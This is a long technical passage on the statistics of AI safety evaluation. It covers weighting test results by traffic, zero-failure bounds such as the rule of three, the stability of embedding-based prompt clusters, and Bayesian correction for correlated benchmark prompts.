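The classifier's error rate on held-out test data was much higher, at 1.80 percent. If the data follow the operational profile, as the researchers assume, that error rate estimates the same quantity as the weighted sum, so the two should be close. Zhao and colleagues attribute the low figures to the classifier's robustness to small changes. The rule for empty cells probably contributes too. If the classifier mislabels everything in an empty cell, the rule takes the classifier's wrong answer as the correct label and counts the cell as free of failures. The researchers acknowledge that the rule doesn't work where a classifier performs worse than chance.

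They also report an upper bound of 0.4899 percent at 97.5 percent confidence, barely above the estimate. Their formula adds 1.96 standard deviations to the estimate, but the published bound equals the estimate plus 1.96 times the figure they list as the variance. If that figure is the variance, the bound should be about 0.9 percent.

A grid is impossible in many dimensions. Cutting each dimension of a 768-number embedding into 250 parts would create at least 10^1800 cells. Zhao and colleagues therefore suggest testing only the busiest cells, such as those that together receive 99 percent of the traffic, and assuming that the model always fails in the rest. This adds one percentage point to the estimate, which is acceptable for some products but far too much for a claim about rare failures.

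In a later paper, Dong, Huang and colleagues (2021), in *Reliability Assessment and Safety Arguments for Machine Learning Components in System Assurance*, compress images before estimating the traffic density. They use an autoencoder, a network that reduces an image to a short list of numbers (8 or 16 in their tests on standard image collections) and can rebuild an approximate image from the list. They rebuild recorded images in this way and test small variations in the pixels around each. Since they cannot test around every image, they draw k of them at random and average the failure rates, weighting each by its estimated traffic density w_i:

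λ ≈ Σ w_i λ_i / Σ w_i

The method also assumes that most of the uncertainty comes from the choice of the k images and that errors in the individual densities and failure rates are negligible.

The weights also seem to count the traffic twice. The recorded images are assumed to occur in proportion to traffic, so a plain average over a random sample of them would already estimate the failure rate. Suppose two equally large areas receive 90 and 10 percent of the traffic. A random sample of recorded images splits 90 to 10, and weighting by density changes the ratio to 81 to 1, which gives the busier area about 99 percent of the weight. An evaluator who draws test prompts from traffic should not weight them by traffic again.

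### Why prompts break the assumptions

The three questions about paracetamol probably share a region but need different answers, so a region of prompts has no single correct label. Smaller regions would not solve this, because there is no minimum distance between prompts with different correct answers, which may differ only in a single number. Zhao warns that closeness in embedding space does not show that two prompts require the same thing from a model. Even a single prompt has many acceptable answers in different words, so a majority vote over a model's answers, as used for the empty cells, has no clear meaning.

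The weighted sum still works despite this problem, because it requires only a count of failures in each region. Aghazadeh-Chakherlou and colleagues mark every answer as a pass or a failure and never assign a label to a region. However, evaluators can no longer create tests whose correct answers they know in advance, so someone has to judge each answer, and the judge makes mistakes. If a judge misses a fifth of all failures, a bound of 1 percent on the failure rate becomes 1.25 percent. False alarms distort low rates much more. If a judge wrongly flags 1 percent of good answers, a model that fails on one prompt in 1,000 appears to fail on about eleven in 1,000.

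Zhao and colleagues also assume that inputs spread evenly over each small cell, so they can sample anywhere in it. But most embedding models can't turn an arbitrary position back into text. An evaluator could reword existing prompts instead, but this may change the result. *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions* (2026) generated 25 rewrites of harmful requests and found that rewriting could shift the probability of a harmful answer by several orders of magnitude. The tests in each region should therefore be a random sample of its traffic, in users' own wording.

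### Bounds from tests without failures

A model that passes every test may still fail sometimes. If its failure rate is p, it passes n independent tests with probability (1 − p)^n. The usual 95 percent upper bound is the value of p at which this probability falls to 5 percent:

(1 − p)^n = 0.05, so p ≈ 3/n

If n independent tests produce no failures, the 95 percent upper confidence bound on the failure rate is about 3/n. Statisticians call this the rule of three, and the 3 comes from the natural logarithm of 0.05, which is −2.996. After 520 tests without a failure, the size of AdvBench, the exact bound is 0.57 percent. With one failure, the bound rises to about 4.7/n.

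The rule also gives the number of tests a claim requires. Suppose Zhao will accept a customer-support model only if the 95 percent upper bound on its rate of serious failures in billing-dispute conversations is below 2.5 percent. Zhao then needs at least 119 such conversations without a serious failure.

The next table applies the rule and the weighted sum to a map of three regions. Nobody has tested region C, so its failure rate could be anything up to 100 percent.

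| Region | Share of traffic | Tests | Failures | Upper bound | Contribution to the total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 60% | 300 | 0 | 1% | 0.6 points |
| B | 30% | 100 | 0 | 3% | 0.9 points |
| C | 10% | 0 | – | 100% | 10.0 points |
| Total | 100% | 400 | 0 | | 11.5% |

Nearly all of the 11.5 percent comes from the untested tenth of the traffic. A hundred tests there without a failure would lower the total to 1.8 percent, whereas further tests in region A could lower it by at most 0.6 points.

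The evaluator could also reach 1.8 percent without new tests by merging C into B, but the merged region's bound would be invalid. The region would have 100 tests for 40 percent of the traffic, and its bound of 3 percent requires those tests to be a random sample of that traffic, but none of them came from the former region C. Kaur's counterexample applies within each region as well as to the whole map.

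Adding up bounds also lowers the confidence level. Each 95 percent bound is too low in up to 5 percent of test runs, and the bounds for A and B may fail in different runs, so both are guaranteed to hold in only 90 percent of runs. To restore 95 percent confidence, the evaluator can compute each bound at 97.5 percent, which replaces the 3 in the rule with 3.7 and raises the total to 11.8 percent.

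When no test has failed, a joint calculation gives a tighter bound. Adding the separate bounds combines the worst case for A with the worst case for B, but a model that failed on 1 percent of prompts in A and 3 percent in B would pass all 400 tests only about once in 400 runs. The joint calculation instead finds the highest total failure rate at which a model would still have a 5 percent chance of passing every test. For the tested regions, this is about three times the largest value of w_k / n_k, where n_k is the number of tests in region k. Region B has the largest value, 0.3/100, which gives 0.9 percent. Adding ten percentage points for region C gives a total of 10.9 percent at the full 95 percent confidence.

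### Random draws from the traffic

If the evaluator instead draws the 400 prompts at random from the traffic and the model passes them all, the overall failure rate is at most 3/400, or 0.75 percent. This bound doesn't depend on regions, the embedding model or the number of clusters, and it holds even if the language model behaves differently on similar prompts. About 40 of the 400 prompts fall in region C even if nobody knows the region exists. The random draw provides the link between tests and traffic that the counterexample lacked. *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment* (Williams, Sheahan and colleagues, 2026) estimates failure rates at OpenAI this way.

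Dividing such a sample into regions and adding up the bounds makes the result worse. Region k receives about w_k n of the n tests, so its bound is 3/(w_k n), and its contribution to the total is:

w_k × 3/(w_k n) = 3/n

Every region, however small, contributes 3/n, so K regions give a total of 3K/n. For three regions and 400 tests, the total is 2.25 percent, compared with 0.75 percent without dividing the tests into regions. For 1,000 regions and 100,000 tests, it is 3 percent, compared with 0.003 percent. An evaluator who has a random sample and needs only the overall rate is better off ignoring the regions.

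### What regions add and what they cost

Regions are useful when the tests are distributed differently from the traffic. Suppose the model passes all 400 tests in regions A and B but fails 10 of 200 in region C, where the evaluator ran extra tests because they suspected trouble. The raw failure rate is 10 in 600, or 1.7 percent. Weighting C's 5 percent failure rate by its 0.1 share of traffic gives an overall rate of 0.5 percent, which corrects for the extra tests. Zhao describes the general method, importance sampling, in which an evaluator tests failure-prone cases more often than they occur in use and then reweights the results. Reweighting can't correct for a kind of prompt that the tests never include.

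The evaluator can also reuse the results when traffic changes. If region C grows from 10 to 30 percent of the traffic and A shrinks by the same amount, the estimated failure rate rises from 0.5 to 1.5 percent. This works only if the prompts within each region remain similar to the earlier ones.

Regions also help to locate weaknesses when tests are few. In *FailureScope*, Saban (2026) grouped 1,253 benchmark tasks, each failed by at least one leading model, into 25 clusters, based mainly on which of 18 models failed each task and only slightly on its text. Saban wanted to rank the clusters by how badly a new model would do on them. The sampling method aimed for three tests in every cluster and distributed the rest in proportion to cluster size. Saban compared the resulting ranking with the true one using Kendall's τ, which is 1 for a perfect match and around 0 for an unrelated order.

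| Tests | By cluster | At random | Balanced across benchmarks | Most uncertain tasks first |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50 | 0.81 | 0.34 | 0.64 | 0.66 |
| 100 | 0.74 | 0.54 | 0.76 | 0.72 |
| 500 | 0.82 | 0.80 | 0.85 | 1.00 |

Sampling by cluster was clearly best with 50 tests but had lost its lead at 100. A minimum of three tests in each of 25 clusters would take 75 tests, so with 50 the method probably fell short of the minimum in some clusters. The result is also about ranking the clusters, which takes much less evidence than putting an upper bound on the failure rate in each one. After three tests without a failure, that bound is still 63 percent.

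Bounding the failure rate in every region takes far more tests than bounding the overall rate. To show with 95 percent confidence that the failure rate in one region is below 0.1 percent, an evaluator needs about 3,000 tests there without a failure. For 1,000 regions, this makes three million tests, and up to 50 of the bounds could still be expected to be too low. For all 1,000 bounds to hold together with 95 percent confidence, the evaluator needs about 9,900 tests per region, or almost ten million in total. Showing that the overall rate is below 0.1 percent takes only about 3,000 random draws without a failure. But the overall rate can be that low even if the model always fails in a region with 0.05 percent of the traffic, which only testing every region would rule out.

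### Related tests

The rule of three requires independent tests. Test authors often write many versions of the same request, and a model that passes one is then more likely to pass the others. The intra-group correlation ρ measures how strongly the outcomes within a group agree. It is 0 if they are unrelated and 1 if a group always passes or fails as a whole. For n tests in groups of m, survey statisticians calculate a design effect and divide by it to get the effective sample size:

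n_eff = n / (1 + (m − 1)ρ)

Even a weak correlation within groups can substantially reduce the effective sample size when the groups are large. In Kaur's example, groups of 25 have a correlation of 0.1. The design effect is 1 + 24 × 0.1 = 3.4, so the effective sample size is about 29 percent of the nominal one.

Kaur warns against using the effective sample size, which describes how precisely the tests measure an average, as the number of tests in an exact bound. For 500 tests in 20 groups of 25, with no failures and the same correlation of 0.1, the rule of three gives an upper bound of 0.6 percent on the failure rate, or 2.0 percent if the effective sample size of 147 replaces 500. Kaur instead recommends a beta-binomial model, in which each group has its own failure rate drawn from a beta distribution. This gives a bound of about 1.2 percent. Using the effective sample size is too cautious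 here because the bound depends on the chance of seeing no failures, and the design effect describes how much the number of failures varies.

A clean result provides no estimate of ρ, since outcomes that are all the same can't reveal which tests tend to fail together. The evaluator has to take the correlation from another model that failed some of the same tests, or assume a high value. (Later work estimates the overcounting with a Bayesian model of clusters.)

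Repeating a prompt also creates related tests. Tunctürk and colleagues had three models extract hazard warnings from web pages about nine chemical substances. They submitted each page ten times to each model and obtained 267 usable results, with an effective sample size they put between 9 and 267. The best model failed none of its runs. When they treated every run as independent, they estimated its failure rate at 0.05 to 3.6 percent, depending on the prior assumptions. When they counted each substance only once, the range widened to between 0.4 and 33.5 percent.

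An evaluator who repeats prompts also has to state whether the failure rate counts prompts or answers. *Prioritizing Repeated LLM Evaluation for Hidden Failure Discovery* (2026) reports how often a Qwen model gave unsafe answers to 5,694 prompts. With five answers per prompt, 7.5 percent of answers were unsafe, and the share was almost the same with 150. But the number of prompts with at least one unsafe answer rose from 771 (14 percent) to 1,554 (27 percent). The share of answers estimates how often a user would get an unsafe one, while the share of prompts depends on how many times the evaluator repeats them. Kaur found that Anthropic's model card for Claude 2 reports four harmful cases among 328 prompts, with five answers sampled for each, but not how many of the 1,640 answers were harmful. So readers can't calculate the failure rate per answer.

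When an expert tries to break a model with 100 prompts, choosing each based on the model's last answer, the tests are not independent, so Kaur counts the whole campaign as one trial.

### Sample sizes for rare failures

For each failure rate, Kaur calculates how many independent tests an evaluator needs so that the chance of seeing no failure is below 5 percent. The last two columns give the chance of seeing no failure in 520 tests, the size of AdvBench, and in 2,100 tests, the size of the largest of the eight safety test sets Kaur reviewed.

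| True failure rate | Tests needed | Chance that 520 tests find none | Chance that 2,100 tests find none |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 100 | 299 | 0.5% | below 0.1% |
| 1 in 1,000 | 2,995 | 59.4% | 12.2% |
| 1 in 10,000 | 29,956 | 94.9% | 81.1% |
| 1 in 100,000 | 299,572 | 99.5% | 97.9% |

A test set of ordinary size can rule out failures that occur once in 100 prompts, but it will usually miss those that occur once in 10,000. On a service with ten million prompts a day, a rate of one in 100,000 means 100 failures a day. Comparing two models' failure rates takes more tests than setting an upper limit on one model's rate. To have an 80 percent chance of detecting a drop in the failure rate from 1 percent to 0.5 percent between an old model and a new one, an evaluator needs about 3,700 prompts for each model.

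Knowing where failures occur can greatly reduce the number of tests needed. Suppose a model fails on a tenth of the prompts in one region, which receives 0.1 percent of the traffic, and nowhere else. The overall failure rate is one in 10,000, so an evaluator drawing prompts at random from traffic would need about 30,000 for a 95 percent chance of finding a failure. An evaluator who already suspects that region needs only 29 tests there for the same chance. Without that suspicion, the evaluator would have to run 29 tests in each of 1,000 such regions, or 29,000 in total, which is hardly fewer than random drawing requires.

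## Whether the same regions appear again

The formulas for coverage and failure rates take the map of regions as given. If an analyst runs the clustering again and gets a different map, a region that had 100 tests and no failures may no longer exist. The coverage argument therefore assumes that another run would find much the same regions. Whether it does may depend on what the analyst changes between the runs:

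- *The random seed.* K-means usually starts from randomly chosen centres, and the seed is the number that determines the choice. The prompts and settings stay the same.
- *The sample of prompts.* The analyst draws other conversations from the same traffic.
- *The embedding and settings.* The analyst switches to another embedding model, algorithm, number of clusters or summary question.
- *The time.* The analyst clusters later traffic, so the sample is new and users' habits may have changed too.

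A map of prompt clusters can be stable in one respect and unstable in another. Clustering the same prompts again with the same seed normally reproduces the map, but doesn't show what another sample would have given. Stability over time is the hardest to measure, because two months of traffic differ by chance even if users behave as before. To allow for this, an analyst can split one month's traffic into random halves and cluster each half. A difference between the maps of two months is evidence of a change over time only if it is larger than the difference between the maps of the two halves.

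### Comparing two maps

The numbers that an algorithm gives its clusters are arbitrary, so region 17 in one run may be region 242 in the next. Analysts therefore compare pairs of prompts and count how many pairs share a cluster in both runs. The most common measure is the adjusted Rand index, which Lawrence Hubert and Phipps Arabie published in 1985:

ARI = (S − E) / (M − E)

S is the number of pairs that share a cluster in both groupings. Of the N pairs, A share a cluster in the first grouping and B in the second. E = AB/N is the number of pairs expected to share a cluster in both groupings by chance, and M is the average of A and B. The index is 1 for identical groupings, about 0 for unrelated ones, and negative when the groupings agree less than expected by chance.

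Suppose one run groups six prompts as abc|def and another groups them as ab|cdef. The six prompts form 15 pairs. Six pairs share a cluster in the first run, seven in the second, and four in both (ab, de, df and ef). The number expected to share a cluster in both runs by chance is E = 6 × 7 / 15 = 2.8, and the mean of the two runs' counts is M = 6.5, so the adjusted Rand index is (4 − 2.8) / (6.5 − 2.8), or about 0.32. When two maps come from different samples, the analyst can assign the same set of prompts to clusters in each map and compute the index for those prompts.

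A stable map is different from a stable score computed on it. The next table adds a third grouping and assumes that each of the six prompts receives a sixth of the traffic.

| Grouping | ARI with the first grouping | Traffic covered by tests at c and d | Traffic covered by tests at a and f |
|---|---|---|---|
| abc\|def | 1 | 100% | 100% |
| ab\|cdef | 0.32 | 67% | 100% |
| abd\|cef | −0.11 | 100% | 100% |

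With tests at c and d, traffic coverage falls from 100 to 67 percent in the second grouping, although only c has changed group. Both tests are now in the same region, and the region containing a and b has no test. With tests at a and f, coverage is 100 percent in all three groupings, even though the third agrees with the first less than would be expected by chance. An evaluator who finds the same coverage in every run therefore can't conclude that the regions are stable.

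The index can also stay high when a small region is lost. Suppose 1,000 prompts form two clusters of 495 and one of 10, and a second run merges the small cluster into one of the large ones. The index is still 0.98, because the ten prompts are in very few of the pairs. If the test set had reached only the two large clusters, the merge would raise region coverage from 67 to 100 percent. For safety testing, where small regions may matter most, the evaluator should also check what share of each region's prompts stays together in another run.

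### What the theorems say

Kleinberg (2002), in *An Impossibility Theorem for Clustering*, proved that no clustering method can meet three conditions that each look reasonable:

- *Scale invariance.* Multiplying all distances by the same factor leaves the clusters unchanged.
- *Richness.* Every possible grouping of the points is the result for some set of distances.
- *Consistency.* Moving points in the same cluster closer together, and points in different clusters further apart, leaves the clusters unchanged.

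Any two of the conditions can be satisfied together. Kleinberg shows this with single linkage, a form of agglomerative clustering that repeatedly merges the two clusters whose nearest members are closest. Stopping at a fixed number of clusters violates only richness, stopping at a fixed distance violates only scale invariance, and stopping at a fixed fraction of the largest distance violates only consistency.

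K-means with a fixed k also lacks richness, since it can't return any other number of clusters. Kleinberg proved that it violates consistency too. In an example similar to the one in the proof, 100 cooking prompts are all at distance 1 from one another, and ten food poisoning prompts are 0.1 apart and 1.1 from every cooking prompt. With k = 2, k-means separates the two subjects, which gives J = 49.5. Splitting the cooking prompts in half and adding the food poisoning prompts to one of the halves would give J = 55.0.

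Suppose a new embedding model distinguishes baking from grilling, reducing the distances within each half of the cooking prompts to 0.5 and leaving all other distances the same. Separating cooking from food poisoning now gives J = 31.2, but separating baking from grilling gives J = 21.3, so the food poisoning prompts no longer have their own region. This happens even though nothing about those prompts has changed and the new distances fit the old clusters better.

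Stable regions are compatible with the theorem. It treats a clustering method as a function that always returns the same clusters for the same distances, so it has no bearing on whether clusters change with a new random seed or a new sample. A method can violate consistency and still produce the same map in every run. Kleinberg also shows that the conflict disappears under a weaker form of consistency, which allows the new clusters to be subdivisions or mergers of the old ones. But no method can meet all of the original conditions, so an evaluator can't defend a map by saying that the algorithm simply found the groups in the data.

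Analysts often choose the number of clusters, k, by clustering several samples with each candidate value and keeping the most stable one, whose clusters vary least between samples. The reasoning is that an algorithm given too many clusters has to split a real group at an arbitrary place, and one given too few has to merge real groups arbitrarily. Ben-David, von Luxburg and Pál showed in *A Sober Look at Clustering Stability* (2006) that this reasoning often fails. They measure the disagreement between two clusterings as the probability that two random points share a cluster in one but not in the other. They call a method stable if the expected disagreement between clusterings of two independent samples approaches zero as the samples grow.

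They proved that a method that minimises an objective such as J is stable whenever a single clustering gives the lowest value, whether or not its clusters match any real groups. In one of their examples, points are spread evenly over two intervals, from 0 to 4 and from 12 to 16, so the sensible number of clusters is two. With k = 3, k-means has to split one of the intervals, and both choices are equally good, so different samples give different results. But if one interval holds slightly more of the points, splitting that one is always better. K-means is then stable with three clusters, and a stability test no longer gives evidence that three is the wrong number. They expect few real datasets to be perfectly symmetric, so stability should be common in large samples.

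In another of their examples, the points are spread evenly between 0 and 1 and form no groups. K-means is still stable for every k, because cutting the interval into k equal parts is the single best solution. This slightly helps the coverage argument, because the evaluator needs repeatable borders more than natural ones. Even if conversations form a continuum, as Tamkin and colleagues believe, k-means could draw the same borders each time, just as an engineer can cut altitude into the same 30-foot bins. But the evaluator can't cite that repeatability as evidence that each region contains one kind of use.

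The result describes an ideal case, where the algorithm finds the best solution and the sample is extremely large. The usual k-means procedure can stop at a worse solution. With finite data, it may also choose among many solutions that are nearly as good as the best, as is probably the case for a map with hundreds of regions. *Stability of k-Means Clustering* (Ben-David, Pál and Simon, 2007) completed the theory for k-means by showing that its stability depends on how many optimal solutions exist. Ben-David and von Luxburg (2008) proved that instability is limited if few points lie near the borders between clusters, though many points near the borders don't necessarily make a clustering unstable. They also found that, without strong assumptions about the data, no guarantee can link the stability measured in a finite sample to its true value. If the borders run through areas full of ordinary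 conversations, theory alone can't establish whether the regions are stable, so their stability has to be measured.

### Measurements on text

Egger (2026), in *TriTopic*, reports that standard ways of clustering texts often reach an adjusted Rand index of only about 0.72 between runs. With many clusters of equal size, moving 15 percent of the texts to other clusters at random would give roughly the same value. Egger uses the figure to argue for TriTopic, a rival method, and doesn't say which texts, settings or number of runs it comes from, so it is at best a plausible rough estimate.

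Egger's benchmark, which has a clearer design, compares four methods on four collections of news, discussion posts and scientific abstracts, with five settings for the number of topics and three seeds each. Egger scored each run from 0 to 1 on how well its clusters matched the known categories. The scores varied little between seeds, with a standard deviation of 0.026 for BERTopic, which combines UMAP with HDBSCAN, and 0.007 for TriTopic. But two runs can get the same score and still group many of the texts differently, so these small deviations don't contradict the figure of 0.72.

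Miller and Alexander (2025), in *Moving Past Single Metrics*, compared the groupings themselves. They embedded 30,000 short biographies from political Twitter accounts with MiniLM and clustered them with a Gaussian mixture model, which fits overlapping bell-shaped clouds to the data. They ran three tests for up to 20 clusters, with 100 repetitions of each:

- They kept a random 80 percent of the embedding's 384 dimensions.
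- They kept a random 80 percent of the biographies.
- They changed only the random seed.

The researchers compared each result with the original clusters using adjusted mutual information, which measures how much knowing a text's cluster in one grouping helps predict its cluster in the other. Like the adjusted Rand index, it is 1 for identical groupings and about 0 for unrelated ones. The scores were generally above 0.7, and the researchers conclude that the clusters are robust to all three changes.

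They also followed the clusters as k rose from 1 to 20, and new clusters mostly came from splitting old ones. Of the 209 clusters in the maps with 2 to 20 clusters, all but eight drew at least half of their members from a single cluster in the previous map. Splitting a region can never raise traffic coverage, but redrawing borders can. If prompts clustered like these biographies, traffic coverage would therefore fall fairly steadily as the map became finer.

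The tests were mild, however. They compared each 80 percent sample with the full collection it came from, so the two groupings shared most of their data. Two independent samples would probably agree less. Dropping a fifth of one model's dimensions is also a smaller change than switching to another model. Miller and Alexander point out that they used only one dataset, one embedding and one algorithm. Their largest map had 20 clusters, compared with 400 for Jung and colleagues and many thousands for Clio.

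Finer clusterings may be less stable. *Clozing the Gap* (2026), a study of reading times, clustered the vocabulary of the language model GPT-2 five times for each of several values of k. The adjusted Rand index between runs fell as k grew, although it stayed far above zero. Single tokens are very different from prompts, but the result gives evaluators a reason to measure stability at the k they use.

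Even perfectly repeatable groups may not be real. Magsarjav, Mitchell and colleagues (2025) tested this in *Repeatability is not recovery* using Latent Dirichlet Allocation (LDA), a topic model. Unlike clustering embeddings, LDA treats each document as a mixture of topics and each topic as a set of probabilities for words. The researchers generated artificial documents from ten known topics so that they could compare LDA's results with the correct answer. For each of five kinds of topic, from completely separate to heavily overlapping, they generated 50 collections of 1,000 documents and fitted LDA to each collection 50 times.

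The topics from repeated fits were generally more similar to one another than to the true topics, and this held for all five kinds when the researchers compared the complete word probabilities. But when the true topics had no words in common and the researchers compared only each topic's ten most probable words, LDA recovered the true topics at least as well as it repeated its own. The gap between repeating and recovering topics thus depends on how distinct the groups are, and conversations may not form very distinct groups. K-means might do better or worse than LDA, but the experiment shows why a recurring region doesn't prove that a separate kind of use exists.

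### Rankings last longer than percentages

Mehri and colleagues' comparison of real and simulated users comes closest of these studies to testing coverage, because it computes scores from the share of conversations in each cluster. The researchers clustered descriptions of behaviour under six headings, including how the user makes requests, supplies background and responds to answers. The descriptions are meant to leave out the subject of the conversation. The researchers ran k-means five times and kept the run with the lowest J.

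Fifteen graduate students checked the clusters by looking at 25 sets of three descriptions, two from one cluster and one from another, and picking the odd one out. They were right 86.7 percent of the time, compared with 33 percent for guessing. This is good evidence that the clusters group similar behaviour, but weaker evidence that the borders between them are in the right place, because the odd description came from a random other cluster, which is usually far away. The students also saw clusters from only one map, so the check doesn't show whether another run would produce the same clusters.

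The researchers then varied the method and compared the resulting rankings of the 24 simulators. The table gives the rank correlations for the Jensen–Shannon divergence.

| What changed | Comparisons | Rank correlation |
|---|---|---|
| Embedding model | Each pair of three models | 0.87 to 0.97 |
| Clustering algorithm | Each pair of three algorithms | 0.97 to 0.98 |
| Number of clusters | 50, 100, 250, 1,000 and 2,000, each against 500 | 0.98 to 1.00 |

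For the other two divergences, the lowest correlation was 0.80, again between embedding models. The rankings therefore stay almost the same when the algorithm or k changes, and fairly similar when the embedding model changes.

The same regions don't appear again when the embedded text changes. On coding, when the researchers embedded descriptions of behaviour, Gemini 3.1 Pro came closest to real users, with a divergence of 0.246, compared with 0.427 for Claude Haiku 4.5. When they embedded the raw conversations instead, Gemini's divergence fell to 0.059 and Claude's to 0.042, and Gemini dropped from first place to sixteenth. Clio's choice of summary question could have a similarly large effect on coverage.

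The correlations in the table are better evidence for comparisons than for percentages, because a rank correlation is unaffected by any change that shifts all simulators equally. If a new embedding merges two kinds of behaviour, every simulator that confuses them may look closer to real users, but the simulators can stay in the same order. Two test sets measured on one map can likewise keep their order when the map changes. A single coverage figure changes with the map because it isn't compared with another figure that shifts too.

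Comparisons can still fail when the candidates are close. *When Can We Work in Embedding Space?* (2026) tried several ways of grouping employment data into between 2 and 10 groups. A text-based method was always best, but which one depended on the number of groups. In the six-prompt example, the tests at c and d cover as much as those at a and f on the first map, but less on the second. An evaluator who says that one test set covers more than another, or has a higher diversity score, should therefore check that the difference is larger than the variation between maps.

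### Freezing, repeating and pruning

The simplest remedy is for the evaluator to fit the regions once, give them a version number and assign all later prompts to them. Coverage in March and in September then refers to the same regions, and any difference comes from the tests or the traffic. The version has to include everything that affects the assignment, such as the cluster centres, the embedding model and the instructions for summaries. If an outside company hosts the embedding model and withdraws it, the evaluator can no longer assign new prompts to the regions. Summaries also add some instability, because a model may summarise the same conversation differently the next time.

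If an analyst reduces the dimensions with UMAP before clustering, saving the random seed instead of the fitted map doesn't guarantee the same regions. *ibUMAP* (2026) ran several UMAP programs five times each with the same seed. One program, cuML, gave identical results on 70 of 71 datasets, but on the remaining one its first run differed from the other four, even though the device and settings were the same.

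A fixed clustering is one of many possible clusterings. An evaluator could try twenty random seeds and keep the clustering on which the existing tests appear to have the best coverage. Publishing the clustering before anyone writes the tests would prevent this, but the cluster boundaries would be just as arbitrary.

The evaluator can instead draw many maps and report coverage on all of them. Magsarjav and colleagues recommend fitting topic models repeatedly because you can't tell from a single fit whether its result is typical. On the first two maps, the evaluator would report coverage of 67 to 100 percent for tests at c and d, and 100 percent for tests at a and f. This favors test sets whose coverage doesn't depend on where the borders fall. The evaluator can also count how often each prompt's region contains a test. With tests at c and d, the regions of a and b contain a test in only half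 of the maps, so a and b are the obvious places for new tests.

The range covers only the choices that the evaluator varies. Maps made with a hundred different seeds but one embedding model will all miss whatever that model doesn't encode, and the range would look reassuringly narrow. The range also isn't a confidence interval, because the maps are not a random sample from any defined population of reasonable maps. Since regions differ from one map to the next, the evaluator has no fixed list of regions for which to report failure rates.

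Keeping only the regions that recur gives such a list. In both of the first two maps, a and b share a region, and so do d, e and f, while c moves between them. The stable regions are therefore ab and def, and c belongs to neither. Egger uses a less strict version called consensus clustering, which records the fraction of runs in which each pair of texts lands in the same cluster, then clusters the texts by those fractions. This still assigns texts like c to a cluster, but averaging over runs makes the result depend less on any one seed. The extra computation is one reason TriTopic took 65 seconds on average in Egger's benchmark, compared with 11 for BERTopic.

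Dropping prompts like c makes the remaining regions more reliable but leaves out part of the traffic. The evaluator should keep that part in the denominator of traffic coverage and test it separately. Otherwise coverage could rise just because the difficult prompts were dropped. Prompts between two regions may also deserve special attention, for example if they combine two subjects, such as medication and alcohol. As with LDA's topics, a region that recurs in every run may still not match a distinct kind of use. Recurrence also doesn't show whether a model behaves the same way throughout the region.

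None of these remedies accounts for new uses by itself. With a frozen k-means map, or even a hundred maps of last year's traffic, a new kind of prompt still counts as covered if the nearest old region has tests. The evaluator can set a maximum distance from the centre, or use a membership boundary like that of Christensen and colleagues, and report the share of new prompts that fall outside. When that share becomes too large, the map needs a new version. Scoring the same test set on both versions for a while would show how much of any change in coverage comes from the new borders.

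A distance limit misses new uses that resemble old ones in wording. Suppose a pharmacy connects a model to its ordering system. The request "get me more paracetamol" may lie close to old questions about paracetamol, well inside a region with many tests, but none of those tests required the model to place an order.

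## Whether a model behaves alike within a region

Clustering groups prompts by the similarity of their text, or of a summary of it. But a coverage claim holds only if a model that does well on the tested prompts in a region also does well on the untested ones. Clio's high accuracy at recovering known topics is no evidence that this condition is met, because two prompts on the same topic can make very different demands on a model.

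Consider two questions from someone who takes warfarin, a drug that slows blood clotting:

- "Which common painkillers are safe to take with warfarin?"
- "Which common painkillers are not safe to take with warfarin?"

The two questions differ only by the word "not", so most clusterings will put them in the same region. Ibuprofen belongs in the answer to the second question, but recommending it in answer to the first could cause serious bleeding. A model that ignores the "not" answers the first question correctly and gives the opposite of the right answer to the second.

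Conversely, a single fault can turn up in many regions. Suppose a model tends to misplace the decimal point when it multiplies by a small fraction, so that it gives 0.05 × 70 as 35 instead of 3.5. It could then miscalculate a drug dose based on body weight, the interest on a loan, and a restaurant tip in a question written in Portuguese. An evaluator who looks at each region separately might find one odd failure in each and miss their common cause.

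A mixed region, such as one with both questions about warfarin, still gives a valid failure rate if its tests are a random sample of its traffic. But evaluators often take tests from a benchmark or write them by hand, and whether the rate is valid then depends on how uniformly the model behaves within the region.

### Predicting results on new prompts

Few regions will be completely uniform, so an evaluator needs a way to measure how uniform they are. One test is whether the model's results in a region predict its results on new prompts there better than its overall average does.

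Count a failure as 1 and a pass as 0. If the evaluator predicts every new result with the overall failure rate λ, the expected squared error is λ(1 − λ). Predicting with the rate λ_k of the prompt's own region lowers the error by the following share, where w_k is the region's share of traffic:

G = Σ w_k (λ_k − λ)² / (λ(1 − λ))

G is 0 if every region has the same failure rate, and 1 if the model either always passes or always fails within each region. Suppose a map has hundreds of equally large regions, and the model fails on 2 percent of prompts in half of them and on 18 percent in the other half. The overall failure rate is 10 percent, and G is 0.0064/0.09, or about 0.07. The map usefully shows that the worse regions have nine times the failure rate of the better ones, but it does little to predict individual results, because the model still passes 82 percent of prompts in the worse regions.

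In practice the evaluator can only estimate the regional rates. With n tests in a region, chance adds about λ_k(1 − λ_k)/n to the squared error. In this example, the regional estimates predict worse than the overall average until each region has at least 14 tests. Smaller regions may be more uniform, but each contains fewer tests. The evaluator therefore has to check the predictions on prompts not used in the estimates, preferably comparing them with predictions from random groups of the same sizes.

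### Clusters fitted to attack results

Researchers at the Alan Turing Institute in the UK have run a version of this test. Llewellyn, Thornton and colleagues (2026), in *Correcting Prompt Dependence in LLM Benchmarks*, began by checking whether benchmark prompts form clusters at all. They embedded 15 sets of prompts, ranging from school mathematics to harmful requests, with all-MiniLM-L6-v2 and computed the Hopkins statistic for each:

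H = Σu / (Σu + Σw)

Here w is the distance from a randomly chosen prompt to its nearest neighbour, and u is the distance from a random position in the embedding space to the nearest prompt. Prompts scattered at random give a value near 0.5. Tightly clustered prompts give a value close to 1, because they are much closer to one another than random positions are to any prompt. The sets' scores ranged from 0.609 for HarmBench's copyright prompts to 0.896 for questions on world history.

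All 15 values point towards clustering, but the lower ones are weak evidence. Text embeddings occupy only a small part of the 384-dimensional space, so random points in that space tend to lie far from every prompt. This raises the statistic even if the prompts form no separate groups. The calculation also doesn't use any model's answers.

The researchers then built a Bayesian model that combines the clusters with test results. It treats the number of clusters as unknown and repeats four steps 10,000 times:

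1. Draw a number of clusters, S, from a prior distribution centred on about half the number of prompts.
2. Merge the prompts by cosine similarity until S clusters remain.
3. Give each cluster a single success rate, starting from the assumption that all rates are equally likely and updating it with the cluster's results.
4. Weight the outcome by how well this clustering explains all the results.

If cluster k has s_k successes and f_k failures, the weight is proportional to a product of beta functions:

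W = Π B(1 + s_k, 1 + f_k)

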